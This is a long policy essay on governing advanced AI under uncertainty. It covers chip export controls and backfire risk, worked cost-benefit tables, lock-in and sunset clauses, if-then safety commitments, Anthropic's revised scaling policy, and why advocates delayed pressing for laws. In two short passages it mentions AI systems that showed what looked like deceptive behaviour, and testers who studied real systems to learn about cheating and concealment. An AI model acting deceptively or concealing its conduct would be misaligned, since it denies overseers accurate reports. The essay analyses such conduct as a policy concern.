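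China makes few AI chips, but that doesn't prove that export controls are the reason. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller considers what would have happened without the controls. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first advanced chipmaking machine in 2019. Miller thinks it would probably have bought many more and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind Taiwan's TSMC. The 2019 delivery is close to fact, and the rest is a reasonable guess. The production figures are also uncertain. Miller cites testimony to Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch's estimate for that year. The lower figure may leave out chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts, many of them stockpiled or smuggled.

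The effect on models is much less clear. Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. They may have limited how many people could use the models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, restricted access to its R1 model early that year, presumably because it lacked chips. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter in October 2026 is weak evidence of how many chips China has, because anyone can run an open-weight model on American hardware.

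Critics of the controls argue that they have built up China's own industry. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* presents Huawei as the main beneficiary, since Chinese customers turned to it when they could no longer count on American chips. The best evidence that controls can build up a target country's industry comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied restrictions that the United States introduced in 2007 on goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. The paper compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods from the 18 removed categories.

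The restricted firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods. The comparison is unusually good because officials had considered restricting both sets of products, but they chose which to keep on the list mainly by military usefulness, not at random. China's government may already have been keenest to develop those goods, in which case some of the increase would have happened without the rule.

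More research also doesn't necessarily produce better technology. The restricted firms imported nearly 90% less of the controlled goods from the United States and did not make up the loss by buying elsewhere. They tried harder to innovate, but that doesn't show they ended up with better technology than if they had kept buying American products. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, use the research to warn that export controls may backfire. Jaya Wen was one of the original researchers, so this isn't independent support.

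Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the finances, rather than the patents, of Chinese companies on the U.S. Entity List. Suppliers need licences to sell listed companies most American technology. Listing cut a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly weaken its solvency. The losses may look larger than they are, because the researchers could not see whether companies had moved business into new firms that weren't on the list. These findings are compatible with those on patents, because being in trouble can lead a company to spend more on research.

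The evidence that the controls pushed China towards open models is weaker. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied code repositories on GitHub around four American policy announcements. Copying of language-model repositories rose more among developers they classed as Chinese, by 0.131 copies per repository per week, or about one extra copy every eight weeks. They had to infer where developers were from the time of day. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours also include the European working day and much of the American morning. One of the four announcements came in early December 2024, less than four weeks before DeepSeek released its V3 model, and that release may explain some of the copying.

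Washington partly reversed course in January 2026, when it began to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, as Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* notes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, argues against such sales, calculating that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while the American licences required the chips to stay in China. By April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales there, according to the newsletter AI Central. Lifting a control doesn't necessarily restore the old dependence. However, China had made self-reliance a national priority in its plan for 2016 to 2020, before the current campaign began, so it would have developed some substitutes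 anyway.

Forecasts differ on the long-term effects of export controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites historical research that found no substantial evidence that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology. If today's controls have as little effect, they will have failed, which is less bad than backfiring.

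Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks* that American firms could lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China, which would go far beyond the present controls. Such losses are a cost, but they would count as backfire only if they weakened American chipmakers so much that China caught up. The think tank CSIS examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed their innovation.

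So far the controls seem to have cut China's computing power by much more than they have stimulated its own production. The balance could change in the 2030s. None of these studies tried to measure whether the controls have made AI safer. The controls might give everyone more time by slowing Chinese development, or they might make Beijing less willing to agree to limits.

### Adding backfire to the worked example

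Suppose again that a policy costs 2 and that the danger, if real, would cause a loss of 50, but that there is now a chance q that the policy increases the loss by 50 instead of preventing it. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected gain from the policy is 50p(1 − q) − 50pq − 2, or 50p(1 − 2q) − 2. The policy is worth adopting when this is above zero.

| Probability that the danger is real | The policy pays only if the chance of backfire is below |
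|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The limit stays below 50% however great the danger, so a policy that is more likely to do harm than to do the same amount of good is never justified. A minister who is very worried about AI can dismiss the objection that a policy costs 2, because 2 is small compared with the expected loss. The minister cannot answer someone who thinks the policy would increase the danger in the same way, because the greater the danger, the more harm a backfire would do.

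The harm a backfire would do matters as much as its probability. If the chance of danger is 50%, a policy that would add only 10 to the harm when it backfires is worth adopting as long as the chance of backfire is no more than 77%. If it would add 200, that limit falls to 18%.

Concentrated power is a different kind of risk, because officials could abuse an enforcement agency even if AI turned out to be harmless. If the backfire adds 50 whether or not the danger is real, the limit is about 5% at a 10% danger and 31% at a 50% danger. Here a higher estimate of danger strengthens the case for acting, because it raises the value of success without making tyranny worse.

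Research into the effects of policies can be worth more than research into the danger. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real and a 30% chance of the original kind of backfire, the policy has an expected gain of 8. Finding out for certain whether it would backfire adds another 8.1, while finding out whether the danger is real adds only 1. Nobody has a well-founded figure for the chance that licensing or a pause would backfire, but the chance surely differs between policies, since a ban in one country could increase the danger in more ways than a reporting duty could.

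### Dean Ball's lock-in argument

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He thinks superintelligence will very probably arrive within 20 years, yet he opposes most proposals to regulate AI. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he argued that "regulation invites path dependency" and could bring about the world that supporters of regulation fear.

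One of Ball's examples is open models. If anyone can run a powerful model, a few AI companies may find it harder to dominate everyone else, so a government that restricts open models could concentrate power by accident. Ball admits that open models might be terrible. He also doesn't know how future systems will learn new skills on the job, so he doesn't want a law that assumes one method. Developers might give them a much larger working memory, which would change little for regulators, or let them alter their own weights as they go, which would create new risks.

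Recent American policy partly supports his view. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act used the same number, although Ball and others had argued that such thresholds would become outdated. But New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Trump revoked Biden's order within 15 months. Lawfare cites the elevator as an example of lawmakers' urge to regulate whatever frightens the public. People still installed elevators all over the world, so the rules on them were at most a burden.

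Wiblin objected that if a government waits until the danger is clear, it may not have time to build what it needs, whereas passing a rule early lets officials learn from mistakes and revise it. He conceded that governments often don't revise rules after passing them, which is much of Ball's worry.

The law professor Peter Salib replied more sharply to Ball and two other writers in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He observed that they accepted the need for laws against AI catastrophes but opposed each one proposed. They complained of vague terms, understaffed enforcers and burdens on small firms, but one could say the same of any law. Salib saw little prospect of a better federal law.

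Salib responds well to the objections about cost and failure, but those objections don't address whether a bill would do more harm than good. A bill can be better than every available alternative and still be worse than no bill. The content of the two bills he defended, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, helps his case more. Both let companies choose their own safeguards and covered only those spending over $100 million on training, and it is hard to see how such a law would increase the danger as much as reduce it. Ball's argument is much stronger against restrictions on open models, where he can describe how they would cause harm.

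Ball's record fits this distinction. He opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview, released soon after SB 1047's final amendments, convinced him that AI was advancing faster than he had thought. He also said he would not base public policy on a vision of the future in which he was only 60% or 70% confident. If that meant a 30% to 40% chance that a policy would backfire and do as much harm as the danger it was meant to prevent, he would be right to hold back if the probability of that danger were 10%, but wrong if it were 50%.

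### Governments that cite backfire

In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government published its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It declined to legislate yet for the most capable models, arguing that binding rules introduced too soon might fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Ministers did not claim that a law would make AI more dangerous, and they expected every country to need legislation once it understood the risks better. By the reasoning of the worked example, a high enough estimate of danger would have outweighed most of their reasons for delay.

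Labour won power that July after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Britain still has no such law. The proposed power to inspect AI companies would help officials learn more before they write broader rules. Burnham's government has not published a new argument that legislation would backfire, so the delay now seems to come more from disagreement about what the rules should cover.

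When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one reason he gave was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That could cause harm, because people who feel protected may take fewer precautions. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. Either he had come to think the risk was small or it had never been his main objection.

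In Washington, opponents of regulation often say that it would let China take the lead in AI. That would hurt American prosperity, and it could also make AI less safe overall if Chinese developers took less care than American ones. The safety argument needs evidence about how careful each country's developers are, which politicians seldom offer. Congress is meanwhile preparing to tighten chip controls, although there is better evidence of unwanted side effects from such controls than from any safety law.

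### Whether inaction faces the same test

Belrose put the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. That presumption is sensible for most technologies, but it means that people who would hold off on a moratorium don't have to show that holding off is safe. Companies are already racing even though there is no pause. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI concentrates power by default, and Ball himself worries about what would happen if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion.

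A policy can also lock in inaction. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Salib pointed out that no federal law on AI catastrophes existed to replace them and none was likely soon. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anyone who opposed state laws because early decisions are hard to reverse had the same reason to oppose the ban.

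In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie answers fears of lock-in by saying that the present regime is already flawed. That answer isn't enough on its own, because a flawed regime can get worse. But it does mean a government should compare a proposed rule with what is likely to happen without it, not with a world in which nothing goes wrong.

Governments still have a good reason to treat action and inaction somewhat differently, because they can usually act later if they wait but may find it hard to undo what they have done. *Radical Optionality* builds on this by proposing that governments avoid overregulation for now while preparing to regulate well. But some choices disappear while a government waits. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, for example, the government cannot recall the copies by passing a law later.

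## Choosing policies while the uncertainty lasts

A government that cannot yet tell whether a strict rule would do more good than harm can still prepare to decide. Option-preserving policies, such as training inspectors and collecting incident reports, improve its ability to act later without committing it to a particular rule now. A legislature can also pass a rule that takes effect only if testers find a stated danger, put an end date on a rule it is unsure about, or choose a policy that does tolerably well in many possible futures.

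### What preparation is worth

The policy in the earlier worked example costs 2 and prevents a loss of 50 if the danger is real. If the chance of that is 10%, acting now is worth 3 on average, because the government saves an expected 5 and pays 2. If it could instead spend 0.5 on testers and reporting rules that will reveal whether the danger is real, it could pay for the policy only if it is. It would then have a 10% chance of gaining 48, which is worth 4.8 on average, or 4.3 after subtracting the 0.5 spent on testers and reporting rules.

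| Choice when the danger has a 10% chance of being real | Average gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Act now | 3 |
| Build capacity and wait, if delay loses nothing | 4.3 |
| Build capacity and wait, if delay destroys 26% of the 50 | 3 |
| Build capacity and wait, if delay destroys half of the 50 | 1.8 |
| Wait without capacity and fail to see the danger in time | 0 |

Waiting is therefore better only if delay would lose less than 26% of what acting now would save. This limit depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If the chance of danger is 50%, the limit falls to 2%, because the policy will probably prove necessary and checking first gains little. Building capacity is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes about 1%, but adopting the policy itself is worthwhile only above 4%.

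### Winter and Bullock's five assumptions

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue for preparation on a very large scale in *Radical Optionality*. Its web preview lists five assumptions behind the strategy.

One assumption is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within about ten years. Winter and Bullock don't defend this timeline, but they only need it to be a real possibility. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is compatible with a sizeable chance that transformative AI arrives much sooner.

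They also assume significant uncertainty about how such AI will develop and how best to govern it. There is plenty of evidence for that. But the strategy works best if the uncertainty shrinks in time, and it may not. Good testers could find out whether a model helps people make weapons, but probably not how to control a far more capable system that nobody has built yet. Preparation would help a government react faster there, but would do little to help it decide what to do.

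Another assumption is that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. A sceptic can reply that this comparison assumes AI will be as dangerous as a bomb. As a prediction, though, the assumption has been accurate so far. The Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic in June even though it opposes binding rules on AI.

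The assumption that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate is mostly right. The White House can set up an office quickly, since it had a task force at work by October, but expert staff are harder to get. METR's assessment of Anthropic took four specialists 11 weeks, and Winter and Bullock note that companies can pay such people many times what a government does.

The remaining assumption is that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The 20 April 2026 version of the essay doesn't list this assumption, but still relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. Someone who rejects the assumption can still want governments to build capacity, but loses a reason to avoid strict rules in the meantime.

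### Whether the measures cost companies almost nothing

Winter and Bullock propose reporting and transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers, better sharing of information between governments, more testing, stronger security, and faster hiring of experts. They claim that these measures "would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies", and for much of the list this is true. They say that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. The emails would have needed to include test results and security details, which the companies mostly had already. Whistleblower protection requires almost nothing of a company that doesn't retaliate against them.

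Audits are more of a burden, and Winter and Bullock admit that auditing is "not quite as light-touch". An auditor needs weeks of staff time and access to trade secrets. Security could be a greater burden still. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write voluntary standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts, which leaves little choice to a company that wants those contracts. According to Anthropic (2026), the research institute RAND has described full protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services as "currently not possible".

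Audits and strong security may well be worth having, but a government would have to weigh their costs against their benefits, as with any other rule.

Winter and Bullock worry much less about public money and would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation because the stakes are so high. The worked example doesn't support that. At a 10% danger, perfect information is worth 1.8, even if the possible loss is 50,000 instead of 50. A government facing a loss that large should adopt a policy that costs 2. The information could only save it the 2 in the nine cases out of ten where the danger isn't real.

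High stakes make information far more valuable when the policy could backfire, or when it is very expensive in itself, as a moratorium would be. Winter and Bullock do believe that early regulation of new technologies is often ineffective or counterproductive. Their case for heavy spending rests more on that belief than on the size of the stakes. (Capacity also helps a government carry out whatever it decides, which the example leaves out.)

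### Preparation as law

In the United States, Congress could make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, permanent by law and give it more money. It could also let an agency decide which models the reporting duties cover, so that changing a threshold wouldn't require a new bill. Winter and Bullock illustrate this advantage with SB 1047, which set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A few months after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure exaggerates the drop in cost because it leaves out earlier experiments. The drawback of letting an agency decide is that companies can't be sure whom the rules will cover next year. Winter and Bullock think the bill's drafters probably added the fixed sum to reassure small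 firms.

A government with more powers can also abuse them. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, citing a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that the company has nothing to challenge in court if officials don't have to publish their reasons.

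Winter and Bullock's general answer to such worries is oversight by Congress and the White House, which does little good when the president is the one abusing the power. A statute could do more by requiring officials to publish the finding behind each order, letting the company appeal, and ending the order after a set period. The risk is also much smaller for measures that give officials knowledge and staff instead of power over companies, because an agency that becomes very good at testing models gains few new ways to punish anyone.

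### Commitments triggered by a finding

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works out the if-then commitment on weapons advice mentioned earlier. He imagines a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The trigger is a model that would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then have to block such advice and store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

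Nobody can test directly for this ability, since that would mean letting people build weapons. Volunteers could try the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests instead ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duties begin when a model comes near the trigger.

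The worked example shows why a buffer makes sense. If the government builds capacity and waits, its tests must catch a real danger at least 73% of the time for waiting to be as good as acting at the start. False alarms matter less. If the tests never missed a real danger but raised a false alarm half the time, waiting would still be worth 3.4, because each false alarm loses only 2. A government should therefore set its trigger early when an unneeded response would do little harm, and be more cautious about triggering something like a halt to all training.

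### How Anthropic's triggers fared

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Anthropic called its policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Parts of Anthropic's policy worked. To meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, the company developed programs that screen users' requests and its models' answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy led it to build stronger protections, though the company is judging its own policy.

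The triggers turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Once its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to make a strong case that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models are released before such trials end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain result persuaded few of them.

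In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company kept its existing safeguards. It moved the most demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals it calls nonbinding.

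The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals weren't matching them. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but the second was much broader. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise Anthropic wouldn't honour. Their main worry is that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

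Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In his 2024 paper, he had warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities, and had suggested escape clauses. He also disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. In 2026, Anthropic kept its commitment where it could put the safeguards in place by itself but gave it up where it expected to fall behind, which fits his warning quite well.

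A law could remove that reason for dropping a pledge, at least within one country, because it would bind competitors too. Karnofsky hoped legislators could turn tested commitments into regulation from about 2026. So far, laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but mostly let them choose their own triggers. Anthropic meets such requirements with a separate document, so it could drop the pledge without any change in the law.

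Public promises may have some legal force even without a new statute. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break the commitments they made at the White House in September. If it did, companies would have a reason to promise less. The White House, for its part, had still not released in September the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Unless the public can read the framework, it cannot tell whether anyone has ignored a trigger in it.

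A workable statute would specify the ability, who tests for it, what the developer must then do, and who can lift the restriction. It would also have to cover unclear test results, as Anthropic's were. Congress could apply the duties unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability, which is close to what Anthropic did voluntarily. Someone other than the developer should run the tests, given the incentive that Williams and Freund describe.

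People can also ignore a trigger after agreeing to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 that would have called for a pause once AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. AI systems have since done so, or come close, and nobody paused. The example is a little unfair, because nobody had made that commitment and some harmless mistakes would also look like deception. But it shows how easily people get used to something that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, which is a good reason to write triggers down precisely and in advance.

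### A model of gradual adoption

Triggers are useful when a test can reveal the danger, but sometimes the main evidence of safety is that time has passed without a disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a technology under those conditions.

Every industry in the model starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose quality grows faster. A disaster happens if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Some industries that have switched then can't switch back, and they do damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Society doesn't know whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. A planner should let an industry switch once this year's gain is larger than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance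 that a disaster happens now, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the future losses if it can't.

The best course is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. In the illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under the model's learning rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

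When the possible damage from a technology is larger than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman call their model a first attempt, and some of its assumptions fit advanced AI badly, so the direction of its result is more believable than the 40 or 60 years. In the model, society learns at the same speed however few industries use the technology, whereas testers learned about cheating and concealment by studying real systems. If learning requires use, society learns much less by waiting, and small trials become more attractive. The model also has only one planner and no rival country that might go faster. It covers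 adoption but not development, so it offers no guidance on a dangerous AI system that a company keeps for itself. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

They also show that private companies adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry's use of the technology could correct this, but the government would need to know the likely damage in each industry. A simpler remedy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-damage industries use the technology and bars the others until a set time. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that at least one such policy does better than no regulation. A government can't learn from the proof which industries to bar or for how long.

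### Rules that expire or come up for review

A sandbox of this kind is a restriction with an end date. Legislatures can attach an end date to almost any rule, which partly addresses Dean Ball's worry about lock-in. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. With an end date, the law would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

Suppose that half of the worked policy's cost of 2 falls before a review and half after it. The government acts now, spends 0.5 to find out by the review whether the danger is real, and keeps the policy only if it is. At a 10% danger, this approach is worth 3.4, compared with 3 for acting without a review. It also beats waiting if delay would destroy more than 18% of the policy's benefit of 50. But if lawmakers keep the policy whatever the review finds, the 0.5 is wasted and the value falls to 2.5.

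The choice between expiry and review matters in a legislature that struggles to pass anything, because a rule with an expiry clause lapses if lawmakers do nothing, while a rule with a review clause stays in force. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, so inaction would often decide whether a federal rule survived. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. In 2001 it set some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire after four years, but it made most of them permanent in 2006.

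The EU's AI Act relies on review, and the Commission can update the Act's annexes and training threshold without new legislation. The basic definitions are harder to change, which limits how useful review can be. For example, the Act's duties apply to models instead of the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock describe continuing confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

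An end date does little good if it is too far off. The final version of the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have expired after five years instead of ten, but even five years is a very long time in AI.

Expiry dates suit some rules much better than others. An emergency order to withdraw a model should lapse within weeks unless officials publish a reason to extend it, because such orders are the easiest to abuse. A licensing requirement might run for two or three years. Reporting duties should usually have no end date, since they supply the evidence lawmakers would use to decide whether to renew the other rules. Companies may delay expensive safety work if they expect a rule to lapse, so a very short period can defeat the purpose of a rule that requires investment.

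### Policies that hold up across many futures

With each of these approaches, governments hope to learn more. A government can also choose a policy that would do tolerably well even if it learns nothing more. One method, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to list the possible futures, work out how much worse each policy does than the best choice in each one, and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This method doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

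The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the capacity reveals both whether the danger is real and whether the policy would backfire.

| Future | Loss if the government does nothing | Loss if it acts now | Loss if it builds capacity and then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Real danger, delay harmless | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Real danger, delay destroys half the saving | 50 | 2 | 27.5 |
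| Real danger, policy backfires | 50 | 102 | 50.5 |
| Largest shortfall from the best choice | 48 | 52 | 25.5 |

Building capacity is the best option by a wide margin. Without the backfire row, though, acting now would easily be best, with a largest shortfall of only 2. If officials couldn't discover in advance that the policy would backfire, they would go ahead with it. The shortfall for building capacity would then rise to 52.5, and doing nothing would be the best option.

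The method avoids arguments about probabilities, but people still have to argue about which futures belong on the list. Anyone can defeat a policy by adding a sufficiently awful future in which it fails, even a far-fetched one. The method works best for finding measures that help in many futures and do little harm in the rest. Karnofsky suggests that strong security for model weights may be one, because it guards against many dangers, possibly including some that nobody has thought of yet. Securing the weights also preserves a government's other options, since it can't restrict a model that thieves have already copied.

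A legislature could require an agency to test each major proposal against a published set of futures, including one in which very capable AI arrives within two years and one in which it takes 25. Martin, Bullock and Katzke informally compared three global strategies in this way, and none came out best under every assumption. The agency would help most by identifying the future in which a proposal fails, so that lawmakers could amend it or at least know what to watch for.

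## Which doubts keep people from advocating a policy

Legislators rarely take up a distant danger unless someone presses them to. For years, the people most worried about advanced AI did very little to press them. They mostly wrote papers and advised companies, and many thought proposing laws would be premature or even harmful.

### Waiting for strategic clarity

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that most work on concrete AI policy had to wait until researchers had separated the basic questions. He thought these were so tangled together that hardly anyone could make progress on them. Nobody knew, for instance, whether it would be safer for one country to develop advanced AI or for several, or how to prevent an arms race. He called the work of separating such questions "disentanglement research" and admitted that he had tried it and failed.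 He did not know whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong guess could do lasting damage, because it is hard to get a law passed and later ask for the opposite.

Flynn did advise people to take influential jobs and be ready to move quickly, because he thought the time for action might be very short when it came. His essay now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

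Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called what was missing "strategic clarity", a good enough understanding of the situation to tell which goals are worth pursuing. In 2021 he saw no consensus even on whether faster progress in AI would be good or bad. His doubts mattered more than most people's because his employer paid for much of the work in the field. By 2023 he had a list of policies that he "tentatively" thought would help.

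In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, described what strategic clarity would require. People would need a detailed account of the problem, including its politics, how soon and how suddenly advanced AI will arrive, and who is building it. They would also need to know what anyone could do about it. To choose between the options, they would need a "theory of victory", an explanation of how their efforts could lead to a good outcome.

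Maas distinguished clarity from consensus, in which nearly everyone shares one plan, and from coherence, in which different groups' efforts don't badly interfere with one another. He was unsure that the field needed consensus, since several groups with clear but different plans might do just as well if their efforts were coherent. That standard is much easier to meet than Flynn's. A group that wants a moratorium and a group that wants incident reports can both start work, as long as neither ruins the other's chances.

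Flynn's large questions are still open, yet California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI. A legislature can require developers to report accidents without knowing whether one country or several should lead. Flynn accepted that a few recommendations were safe to make early, but he underestimated how many there were. Waiting probably lost little in 2017, when the systems were weak and few legislators would have listened, but it became much harder to justify after 2022.

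### What the specialists thought

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, aimed to improve strategic clarity by asking people who knew the subject. Max Räuker and Michael Aird wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but broader than a single project. Respondents also gave their theory of victory, their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the date by which they expected AI to transform society.

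A question about funding can reveal fears of harm, because respondents may object to a goal and not just think it useless. But Räuker and Aird left the findings out of their public forum announcement, posted as MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), and at first made readers request access to a folder. Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link that July, partly because his view of the risks and benefits of sharing had changed, but he still expected readers to follow rules on passing the contents on. This secrecy is an example of the caution that the survey was meant to help people overcome. Rules like these also tend to keep such findings out of ordinary debate, although a legislator's adviser would most want to know which goals the specialists feared would do harm.

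In any case, the answers to the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* predate ChatGPT, and one of its authors expressed regret about this in a comment under another copy of the survey.

There was much more agreement about what developers should do. In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety practices, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. A majority backed every practice but one. Someone can think a practice wise and still oppose a law requiring it, so these results are weaker support for legislation than they seem. They do suggest that people who disagree about overall strategy can still agree on much of what a careful company would do.

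### Doubts about timing, size, wording and sign

Doubt about how soon advanced AI will arrive is a poor reason to keep quiet, because laws take years to come into force. In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, estimated that even a bill with strong support from both parties would need at least six to nine months in Congress. An agency would then have to hire staff, write detailed rules and give companies time to comply, so the rules might take effect around October 2027. If campaigners had to build the support first, he estimated that the rules would take effect in 2030. Only someone very confident that dangerous systems are decades away could comfortably wait to start, although the expected arrival date does affect which law to ask for.

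Doubt about how large the danger is matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold above which a policy is worth adopting. In the earlier worked example, that threshold was 4% before the possibility of backfire was included, so two people who put the danger at 10% and 50% should have supported the same law.

Drafters can keep working on a bill's wording after a campaign has begun. CAIP's model bill relied partly on thresholds for training computation, and critics told Green-Lowe that these would go out of date. He replied that the bill created an office whose only job was to revise them. Even if the law became obsolete, he argued, it would have protected people in the meantime. Waiting wouldn't make the drafting easier either, because the technology is changing faster each year. He is right about any law that becomes useless but not harmful when it goes out of date. But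 bad wording can also waste the effort of passing a law, as happened with SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident.

People who are unsure whether a policy would do good or harm should not campaign for it until they have reason to think good is more likely. That doubt should not keep them from campaigning for a different policy. For example, Muehlhauser's doubt in 2021 about whether to speed up AI is directly relevant to a moratorium but hardly relevant to whistleblower protection.

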